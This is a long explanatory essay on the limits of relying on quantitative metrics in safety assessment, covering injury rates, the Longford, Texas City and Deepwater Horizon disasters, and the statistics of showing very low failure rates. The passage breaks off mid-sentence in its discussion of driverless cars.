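# Measurement centrism and its limits in safety assessment

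## What is measurement centrism?

Measurement centrism is the habit of treating quantitative measures as the main or only admissible evidence about safety. Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, is an example. Boards at the plant showed the number of days since the last lost-time injury, meaning an injury that keeps someone off work. Green Left's *Lessons of the Longford gas explosion* reports that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins raised the boards in evidence to a Royal Commission into an explosion at the plant. On 25 September 1998, a vessel there had fractured and released hydrocarbon vapour and liquid, which exploded and burned. Two employees died, eight were hurt, and gas supplies stopped for between 9 and 19 days, according to Kenney, Boult and Pitblado in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*. AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*,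 a summary from Australia's disaster-resilience institute, estimates that 1.4 million households were affected.

The number on the boards may well have been correct. It returns to zero when a worker slips and breaks a wrist, but keeps rising when a vessel is close to fracture. The boards did not cause the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* quotes the commission's finding that the ultimate cause was management's failure to equip employees with "appropriate knowledge to deal with the events that occurred". Hopkins's complaint was that the boards kept everyone looking at what individual workers did. A gap in training was also evidence about safety, but it did not change the number on the boards.

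"Measurement centrism" is a descriptive label. No author launched it as a theory, and people who rely on numbers do not call themselves measurement centrists. The argument behind the label is old and comes in stronger and weaker forms. Long takes an extreme position in *Where is Your Energy Focused in Safety?*, a safety practitioner's blog post that states, "You can't measure safety." That seems too strong. A plant can count the relief valves that fail on test, and a rise in the count is evidence about safety even if it leaves other things out. A milder version of the argument has reached artificial intelligence, where developers and regulators rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, grants that such instruments can be valuable but objects that they belong to the same ecosystem as the models they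 are supposed to check.

### The basic terms

A metric is a number that people produce by a fixed procedure and use to judge or compare. One example is the figure on the Longford boards, which someone resets to zero after each lost-time injury and raises by one every day. A manager who reads it as a sign of how safe the plant is is using it as a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know. Nobody can observe safety directly, so people cannot avoid using some proxies, but they can argue about how good a proxy is.

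That quality is called construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The same reading on a bathroom scale has high construct validity as a measure of weight but low construct validity as a measure of health. Similarly, "days since a lost-time injury" is a reasonable name for the Longford number, but "plant safety" is a poor one.

Engineers separate hazard from risk. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss, such as a tank of flammable liquid next to a furnace. Risk combines how likely the loss is with how severe it would be. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would cost $50 million. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A workshop with a 1 in 2 chance each year of a $100,000 accident has the same expected loss, but few people would call the two places equally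 safe, and their view is reasonable.

Longford was also a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines together produce the outcome. The commission's explanation covers training, supervision and operating procedures as well as equipment. Much of the available evidence about the human and organisational parts is qualitative, meaning it consists of descriptions, reasons, observations and accounts of how something works. Examples include an operator's remark that a valve has become stiff and an engineer's explanation of what happens to the rest of the plant when a pump stops.

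### Older names for the habit

Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech to a marketing conference. The name refers to Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who tried to follow the Vietnam War through statistics such as enemy body counts. Yankelovich described a descent in four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine as far as it went.
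2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important.
4. Conclude that what is hard to measure does not exist. Yankelovich called this suicide.

Rufus Phillips, who served in Vietnam, tells a story that illustrates most of the steps. In 1962 the air force general Edward Lansdale told McNamara that a list of metrics for the war lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara added it in pencil, then erased it with a sarcastic remark that Lansdale could not measure it. The story is only an anecdote, and it comes from McNamara's critics, but it accurately shows the error, which was erasing the factor because it could not be measured. Yankelovich did not object to the rest of the list, and the same speech praised the strengths of McNamara's methods in business and government.

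Muller (2018), a historian who looked at schools, hospitals and police forces, calls a related pattern "metric fixation". It combines two beliefs: that organisations can and should replace experienced judgement with standardised numerical indicators, and that the best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to their scores. *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, published in strategy+business, adds a third belief from Muller's book, that transparency is the same as accountability. It also notes that Muller uses "fixation" only when people keep these beliefs despite the harm that follows. Metric fixation is wider than measurement centrism in one respect, because it includes a theory of incentives. A regulator can accept only numerical evidence without rewarding anyone for their scores.

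The historian Theodore Porter gives a deeper account than Yankelovich or Muller of why people want numbers so much. His *Trust in Numbers* (1995) attributes quantification to distrust, whereas the familiar explanation is that other fields adopt it out of admiration for physics. It argues that officials and professionals turn to explicit numerical rules when outsiders no longer accept their judgement, while a profession that is trusted enough keeps using its discretion. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it suits audiences far outside the small group whose members know and trust one another.

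The main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before it could build. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, attacked the Corps's figures in congressional hearings and forced it to explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. A worse dispute followed over the Kings River in California, where the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, each calculated a dam's benefits by its own method and got contradictory results. The dispute lasted more than a decade, and the solution was to make everyone use the same methods. Porter concludes that powerful opponents had made "mere judgment" suspect and that army engineers had no special love of numbers.

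This argument is about why people demand numbers, and it leaves open whether the numbers are any good. Uniform rules would have ended the quarrel over the Kings River if both agencies had followed them, even if the rules had measured benefits badly. Anyone who sees a safety figure that every party accepts should worry that it may also be a bad measurement.

### Three claims that critics run together

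Critics of the reliance on numbers tend to combine three claims that need different evidence and call for different remedies.

**Numbers can be wrong about risk.** A count may be inaccurate, or it may accurately measure something other than the danger in question, as at Longford. This criticism applies to a particular measure, and people can test it by comparing the measure with what later happens. The usual remedy is a better measure, so someone committed to quantification can fully accept the criticism.

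Judging people by numbers changes how they behave. Muller observes that if police commanders promote officers according to the rate of major crimes in their district, some officers will leave crimes unrecorded or downgrade them to misdemeanours. When surgeons' results become public, some surgeons turn away difficult patients. Yet a police department can use the same crime reports to decide where to send its cars, and surgeons can compare results among themselves and learn from them. The figures may be accurate until someone attaches a reward to them. According to the adage known as Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A more precise instrument does not remove the problem, because the people being measured adapt to that one too.

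**A demand for numbers can shut out other evidence.** This claim distinguishes measurement centrism from the other two complaints. It concerns a rule, written or unwritten, about what evidence a decision-maker will consider, and that rule can do harm even when the other complaints don't apply. An injury rate may be accurate, and nobody's pay may depend on it, but a manager may still dismiss the operator's worry about the stiff valve because it comes without a figure. Engineers on the space shuttle programme faced such a demand for numbers before the launch of Challenger in 1986.

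Experiments support a mild form of the third claim. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made choices that involved a trade-off, for example between two employees with different strengths. Some aspects of the choice were given as numbers and others were not. People gravitated towards the numbers, even though no boss or regulator insisted on them. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a patient deciding about treatment for terminal cancer, who may give life expectancy more weight than it deserves because it is easy to state as a figure and quality of life is not. Still, these were managerial, policy and consumer choices, and a preference for numbers is much weaker than a refusal to listen. It is plausible that plant managers and safety regulators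 have the same tendency, but that is an inference.

### The case for measurement

The people who defend numbers have answers to much of this, and some of the best come out of the critics' own examples.

Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) retells Porter's account of Victorian life insurance, in which British insurers were collecting premiums and then failing, leaving policyholders with nothing. A parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms replied that no objective procedure could do it, that soundness depended on "judgment and discretion", and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". They may have been right about the errors, but policyholders could not inspect an actuary's judgement, and bad companies could claim to have judgement too. Outsiders can check numbers produced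 under a public rule. Porter also says in an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, that people who decide case by case may favour those close to them, which works especially badly for anyone they see as different.

A shared number also allows comparison across sites. A company with forty plants learns little when each manager describes their plant as well run, since each has a different idea of what that means. It can rank the plants by leaks per thousand operating hours, as long as all forty count leaks the same way. The same record can also show a slow trend. If leaks rise from four a year to seven over a decade, staff who stay for three years will probably not notice. Jerome Ravetz makes a similar point about British regulation in "In Numbers We Trust," his 1997 review of Porter in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Britain's informal, closed style of oversight contributed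 to the "mad cow" epidemic, and one of its failures was the lack of a government database of affected cattle and herds. But Ravetz also warns that a calculation becomes meaningless when the people who produce it hide the uncertainty in its inputs.

Measurement can also guard against wishful thinking. The management consultant Douglas Hubbard has made the boldest general case for it. *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), which Hubbard wrote with Douglas Samuelson, cites a survey of 150 studies comparing expert judgement with statistical models, in which the models clearly did better in 144. Hubbard's firm has also trained more than 900 people to state probabilities. Before training, people who said they were 90 per cent certain could be right less than 60 per cent of the time. After about half a day of training, some 80 per cent were close to perfectly calibrated, meaning they were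 right about as often as they expected to be. Hubbard sells this training, so the firm's figures call for some caution. Calibration is also hard to check in safety work, because scoring a forecaster takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and a manager's estimate that an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year can't be tested within that manager's career.

Hubbard's most useful idea is his definition of a measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". Itana (2019), a group of university IT architects, quotes this definition from his book. Under it, a measurement only has to leave someone less uncertain than before, and very few observations can be enough. Many people instead assume that measuring something means knowing it with near certainty, and so conclude that most important things can't be measured.

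Suppose an inspector picks five valves at random from several thousand and finds that they take 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds to close. Half of all the valves are slower than the median and half are faster, so the range from 3.1 to 4.8 seconds can miss the median only if all five valves came from the same half. The chance that all five are slow is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the chance that all five are fast is the same, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 16. If the inspector repeatedly drew five valves, about 94 per cent of the resulting ranges would contain the true median. A range computed from data so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples is called a confidence interval. An inspector who began with no idea whether the valves take two seconds or twenty learns a lot from five timings.

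These measurements improve our knowledge of the typical valve, but a fire may depend on the worst one. If 1 valve in 100 has seized, a random sample of five will contain no seized valve about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). O'Reilly's *Clarifying the Measurement Problem*, a chapter of Hubbard's book, says the first question to settle before measuring is which decision the measurement should support. Hubbard, the strongest advocate of numbers, also makes the first of the critics' claims. In more than 80 decision analyses, Hubbard reports, what clients had been measuring was almost never what they most needed to know, a pattern Hubbard calls "the measurement inversion".

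On the other side, Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, accepts that metrics can complement judgement based on experience. He and Hubbard are closer than their titles suggest, but they might still disagree about the operator with the stiff valve. By Hubbard's definition, the operator's remark is an observation, and a manager who ignores it because it has no number attached discards information. Hubbard would have the manager turn the remark into odds and put them into a model. A critic would ask whether anybody reading the model's output could still find the operator's reasons.

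## Does a low injury rate mean a disaster is unlikely?

The boards at Longford counted the days since one plant's last lost-time injury. Companies that want to compare many sites usually prefer the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). In the United States, a work injury or illness is recordable if it needs more than first aid, causes a loss of consciousness, or leads to days off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The formula scales the number of recordable cases to 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

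TRIR = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A company with 3 recordable cases in 350,000 hours of work has a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.71 per 200,000 hours. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) says the rate has been the main measure of safety performance for nearly fifty years. Clients use it to choose contractors, companies use it to judge managers, and it can affect insurance premiums.

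TRIR is a sensible measure of how often people get hurt at work, but it is less obvious why it should count as evidence about explosions. People who use it that way usually rely on Heinrich's 1931 theory of accidents.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, analysed about 50,000 incidents and arranged them in a triangle. According to the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), the original version had one serious injury at the top, 29 minor injuries below it, and 300 events without injury at the base. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two ideas that safety managers took from the triangle. One is that minor and serious incidents occur in a steady ratio. The other is that they have similar causes, so removing the causes of small accidents also prevents large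 ones.

A manager who treats a low injury rate as protection against disaster is assuming that minor injuries and disasters have the same causes. Suppose a plant has 330 incidents in a year, of which 320 are slips and cuts and 10 are leaks of flammable liquid. New flooring prevents 200 of the slips, so the total falls by about 60 per cent. The plant is still as likely to catch fire as before, because the flooring does not prevent leaks.

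Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports two objections from the safety specialist Fred Manuele to Heinrich's 300-29-1 ratio. Heinrich revised the figures in later editions without explanation, and the original files no longer exist. These are good reasons to distrust the ratio, but minor and severe incidents could share causes even if the numbers are wrong. The best evidence on this comes from Linda Bellamy's 2015 study of 23,000 serious reportable incidents. Minor incidents did carry information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. On that evidence, a company trying to understand large leaks can learn from small leaks but not from sprained ankles.

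### Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate but many leaks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the explosion there on 23 March 2005, which happened when operators restarted a unit that made high-octane components for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours, but none flowed out because an operator had closed the valve that should have released it. Shortly before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, while the control room display showed 7.9 feet.

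The level instrument covered only the bottom few feet of the tower. Once the liquid rose past that range, the reading drifted down while the tower kept filling. A separate high-level alarm failed to go off. The operator couldn't easily work out the problem from the flows either, because the screen showed how much product was leaving the unit but not how much liquid was entering it.

Liquid eventually spilled into a pipe at the top, and its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a drum with a 113-foot stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. The liquid shot out like a geyser, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to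 the drum. It injured another 180 people.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to BP's chief executive for refining. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

Other evidence, much of it numerical, pointed the opposite way. Incidents in which a substance escaped from its pipe or vessel rose 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The site's process safety manager reported in August 2004 that Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of that year's process safety losses across BP's refineries. (Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plant, rather than slips, falls and cuts.) Three people died at the site in 2004. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 found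 an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". A business plan from the week before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its American refineries. The panel added that other companies had made the same mistake.

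Texas City therefore only partly fits the critics' third claim, that a demand for numbers shuts out other evidence. Executives discounted what frightened employees said, but they also discounted numerical evidence in the form of the leak count. Replacing the injury rate with the leak count on the executives' summary sheet might have done more good than scepticism about measurement.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its planned inspections on workplaces where they were high. This is a good policy for reducing ordinary injuries, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called it important, but it drew attention away from sites where accidents were rare but catastrophic. OSHA had visited Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without identifying the danger of a major explosion. After the explosion, it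 found 301 wilful violations of the most serious kind, for which BP paid $21 million.

### Deepwater Horizon

BP had five years to learn from this before the next disaster. It was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

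The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP's corporate policies still focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. Individual employees' performance plans lacked process safety metrics. BP had developed a stronger risk management system after Texas City, but Macondo did not benefit from it. Transocean had recognised that it needed process safety indicators, yet its bonuses gave too little weight to process safety and preventing major accidents.

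In its proxy statement for 2010, Transocean acknowledged the deaths but called the year the best for safety in the company's history, based on its TRIR and an index of how severe incidents could have been. Executives received safety bonuses for the year. After a public outcry, senior executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

The claim was offensive, but it may well have been arithmetically correct. A death and a cut that needs four stitches each add one to the count of recordable cases. Transocean had roughly 18,000 workers, and a workforce of that size works about 36 million hours a year. Over that many hours, 28 extra casualties raise the TRIR by only 0.16, which a modest fall in sprains and cuts on other rigs would cancel out.

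The injury rate is even less sensitive to a danger that has not yet produced an accident. If neglect raises a plant's yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there will still be no explosion in 99 years out of 100, and in those years the neglect may not affect the injury count at all.

Both cases come from investigations of disasters, so they can't show how often a low injury rate goes with a high risk of disaster. Many refineries and rigs with low rates never explode, and nobody investigates them. The two cases do show that a company can have an excellent injury rate and a badly controlled hazard at the same time, and that senior people can take the rate as a reason not to act.

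### How much luck is in the rate?

A separate objection to TRIR applies even if nobody uses it to predict explosions. Most companies have so few recordable injuries that luck strongly influences the figure. Hallowell and colleagues make this case in detail, though Hallowell had used TRIR to measure safety in his own earlier research.

If every hour of work carries the same tiny chance of an injury, independent of every other hour, the number of injuries in a period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A company that works 200,000 hours a year at a true rate of exactly 1 injury per 200,000 hours will have no injuries in 37 per cent of years, one in another 37 per cent, two in 18 per cent and three or more in about 8 per cent, even though its safety hasn't changed.

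A real company has the opposite problem, because it knows the count and wants the underlying rate. The paper uses a formula called the Wilson interval. When injuries are rare, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a count of *k* injuries comes to approximately

*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k* + 0.96)

For one injury this gives 2.92 ± 2.74, or 0.18 to 5.66. If the injury happened in 200,000 hours, those figures are already in TRIR units. A company that reports a TRIR of 1.00 on that basis could therefore have an underlying rate anywhere from one injury in five or six years to more than five a year. For counts this small, more exact methods give a slightly different answer, though Hallowell and colleagues say it is practically the same. The exact Poisson interval for one injury is 0.03 to 5.57, so the uncertainty at the lower end is even greater.

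Suppose the same company has two injuries the next year. Its TRIR has doubled, and a manager may have to explain why, even though the doubling is no evidence of a change. One and two is the most even way to split three injuries between two equal periods.

The paper works through three imaginary companies:

| Company | Injuries | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,128 |
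| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company A is a new business with an early accident, so its rate is close to meaningless. B and C are harder to judge. C looks nearly twice as safe as B, and a client choosing a contractor might well reject B for that reason. Hallowell and colleagues conclude that the two records are statistically indistinguishable because C's distribution fits entirely within B's. But by their own figures, C's interval starts at 0.54, below the start of B's at 0.69. Comparing intervals by eye is also a poor way to test for a difference.

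The difference in injury rates can be tested directly. The companies had 31 injuries between them, and B worked 14 per cent of the combined hours. If the underlying rates were equal, each injury would have had a 14 per cent chance of happening at B, so we would expect four or five there, compared with the seven that occurred. Chance alone would produce seven or more at B about 13 per cent of the time, or about 19 per cent if we also count equally unlikely results in B's favour. Both figures are above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, so the paper's conclusion is correct, although its reasoning does not support it.

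B and C may not be equally safe, even though their records are indistinguishable. The figures are compatible with an underlying rate at B anywhere from about three quarters of C's to about four times C's. A client who had to choose between them today, knowing nothing else, would do slightly better to pick C.

Distinguishing the two companies would also take less data than the paper implies. If both kept the same rates for three years, B would have 21 injuries and C would have 72. Their intervals would still overlap slightly (0.93 to 2.18 for B and 0.64 to 1.01 for C), but the direct test would put the chance of so large a gap below 4 per cent if their underlying rates were equal. The paper's most quoted figure, that a company needs about 300 million hours before it can report a TRIR of 1.0 to one decimal place, is arithmetically correct, but telling a rate of 1.4 from one of 0.8 takes far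 fewer hours.

All these intervals are probably too narrow and so overstate the precision of TRIR, because injury counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. Accidents can injure several people at once, and some hours of work are much more dangerous than others.

### What "96 to 98% random" means

Hallowell and colleagues also studied real data from ten construction organisations and reported that TRIR is "96-98% random". To get this figure, they fitted a statistical model to each organisation's past injuries and checked how well it predicted later ones. They write that the best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials.

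The 96 per cent finding concerns how well a company's history predicts changes in its own injury rate. It does not mean that 96 per cent of injuries have no cause, or that precautions make almost no difference. If one firm averages ten injuries a month and another of the same size averages one, and safety changes at neither, the monthly variation at both is entirely random and no model could predict it. Yet the first firm would have fewer than four injuries in only about one month in a hundred, so anyone could tell which firm was more dangerous. The finding is a strong reason not to reward a manager for a good quarter, but a weaker reason to ignore a large difference that lasts for years. In the same study, TRIR had reasonable predictive power with more than 100 months of data.

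The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years, which seems too large. At 2,000 hours a year each, that would take about 109 million full-time workers, or nearly 11 million for each of the ten organisations. The American construction industry employs around 8 million people in total. A page of key points in the 2020 version gives the period as 17 years, but that would still require about 96 million workers. A version of the paper in *Professional Safety* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) repeats the trillion figure. If the correct figure is 3.26 billion, each organisation would have about 11,000 workers, which is plausible. No known correction or other source resolves the discrepancy.

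The possible error doesn't affect the worked examples, which don't use the data. It matters more for the paper's other main finding, that TRIR had no discernible association with deaths. American construction has roughly 10 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers. At that rate, 3.26 billion hours would include only about 160 deaths, spread over ten organisations and 15 years. With so few deaths, a real but moderate association could easily go unnoticed. Industry-wide trends give the finding some support. ENR's *Matthew R. Hallowell* notes that recordable injury rates in construction had fallen over a decade without a corresponding fall in fatality rates. But that comparison can't rule out an association between TRIR and deaths across companies either.

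### Mines where injuries did predict deaths

Yorio and Moore, researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, studied a much larger number of workplaces, following 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines must report their injuries, hours worked and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls and unplanned explosions. Yorio and Moore used these reports to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next.

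Each additional injury that led to lost or restricted days went with 10 per cent higher odds of a fatal event at a mine the following year, before any adjustment for the mine's size. A mine with more workers has more injuries and more deaths simply because more people are there to be hurt. When the researchers controlled for hours worked and for other types of incident, the increase fell to about 1 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. Severe injuries were a better predictor. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal event compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days had no higher odds than mines that lost none.

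A second study, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and found more support for using ordinary injury counts to predict deaths. After controlling for hours, the odds of a fatal event rose by 2 per cent for each additional lost-day injury, 4 per cent for each less serious reportable injury and 3 per cent for each near miss. These effects are small, but ten additional less serious reportable injuries would raise the odds by almost half. Permanently disabling injuries did not predict deaths, although they had in the earlier study. Yorio, Haas and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and suggest the different years and mines as a possible reason. The 2018 study also entered all the types of incident into its model together, whereas the 2020 study tested each type separately, which makes it more likely that the apparent effect of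 a common type of injury partly reflects the effects of other types.

These results are good evidence that injury figures carry some information about deaths, but much weaker evidence that they can predict a disaster like Texas City. Of the 413 cases in the second study in which a mine had at least one death in a year, 392 involved a single death. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counts as one fatal event, the same as a single miner crushed by a vehicle. So the studies mostly test whether injuries to individuals predict deaths of individuals, which often involve the same kinds of hazard as the injuries.

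Yorio and colleagues also cite research that found the opposite pattern. In construction, efforts to push already low injury numbers towards zero were associated with a greater likelihood of deaths. In commercial aviation, airlines that reported more incidents had fewer deaths. In a comparison of US states, most states with higher fatality rates had lower non-fatal injury rates. Under-reporting is one likely explanation, since a workplace that hides its injuries will have a low rate and may also hide its hazards. A very low rate could therefore be a bad sign, but readers can't tell from the rate alone whether it is.

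### Measuring closer to the hazard

Hallowell recommended replacing TRIR with measures that frequently check the safety system itself. One such measure is the high-energy control assessment, which the INGAA Foundation (2024), a research body for American gas pipeline companies, added to its guidance on safety indicators in August 2024. An observer looks for hazards with enough energy to kill or maim someone, such as a suspended load or a live cable, and records whether each has a control that would protect a worker even if that worker made a mistake. The score is the share of these hazards that have such a control.

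A firm that has one recordable injury a year could easily assess 200 hazards a month, which would give it far more data. If 160 have proper controls, the score is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the observer chose the hazards fairly. The assessments also show a supervisor which load had no exclusion zone under it, whereas a TRIR of 1.00 doesn't identify what to fix. But the INGAA Foundation's guidance shows only that an industry has adopted the measure. Showing that it works would require evidence that crews with higher scores later have fewer deaths. An observer who walks round a site looking for suspended loads might also miss a tower that is filling with hydrocarbons.

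The oil and chemical industries have process safety indicators for that danger. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for a common standard, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases from pipes and vessels, including those that cause a serious injury or exceed a set quantity within an hour. Tier 2 covers smaller releases. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as when a relief valve has to open. Tier 4 covers signs of how well the plant runs its precautions, such as overdue inspections. The board later drew possible indicators from the Macondo blowout, among them well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well.

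Indicators such as leak counts have far better construct validity as measures of process safety than the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), because a leak, unlike a sprained ankle, can be an early stage of a disaster. At Texas City, the leak count was rising while the injury rate improved. But that is only one plant, and investigators chose it because it had exploded. A fair test would include plants where leaks rose without a disaster. The case for these indicators seems to rest more on their closeness to the hazard than on such a test.

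A survey of workers may also be useful. Yorio and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which Trond Kongsvik and others asked 2,188 workers on 28 offshore installations how seriously their workplace took safety. The answers predicted incidents over the following 12 months, and incidents over the previous 12 months also predicted the answers. The Texas City consultants collected similar opinions in late 2004 and found widespread fear of a catastrophe.

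Companies calculate the Tier 1 rate per 200,000 hours worked. It has the same weakness as TRIR, but to a greater degree, because serious releases are much rarer than recordable injuries. A plant with 500 full-time workers that has one such release every ten years, on average, will report a Tier 1 rate of zero in about nine years out of ten.

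## How much does a record without accidents prove?

A plant that reports no serious releases may be well run, or it may not have run for long enough to have one. A short calculation shows which failure rates a clean record can rule out. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects any other. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

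If some value of *p* makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent, we can reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. At the borderline, e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A trial can be a year, an hour or a mile. Ten years without a serious release rule out average rates above 0.3 a year, but not a release every four years on average. A plant that averaged one a year would almost never go ten years without one, so the record is useful evidence, but it falls far short of showing that the plant is safe.

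### One failure in a billion hours

When people can tolerate only a very low failure rate, the rule calls for a very long test. Aviation regulations require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of an airliner's operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. To confirm the rate by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

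In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. If a system just met this requirement, a tester running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure.

One way to estimate a program's reliability is to find faults, repair them and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because the common ones come to light first. Littlewood and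 Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time again.

The other shortcut was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independent versions would have produced.

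Testing cannot establish that software versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter for safety. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about an 8 per cent chance of revealing a joint failure. Engineers who took the absence of joint failures as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

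Testing can meet Butler and Finelli's requirement for some systems that rarely receive inputs. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days. A flight-control system receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would take as long as operating it. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the test equipment then becomes the source of doubt, including whatever decides that an output is correct.

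Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. By the rule above, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini report in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

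Littlewood and Strigini disagree with the engineers who took this work as a reason to give up on numbers, and with those who cited it to defend certifying software by good practice alone. If a calculation shows that nobody has grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service, they count that as a benefit. This is one of the best replies to critics of measurement, since a vague assurance that the software is well tested would have hidden the lack of evidence.

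### 275 million miles

The same sum became famous through driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If no one dies in the test, the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence is

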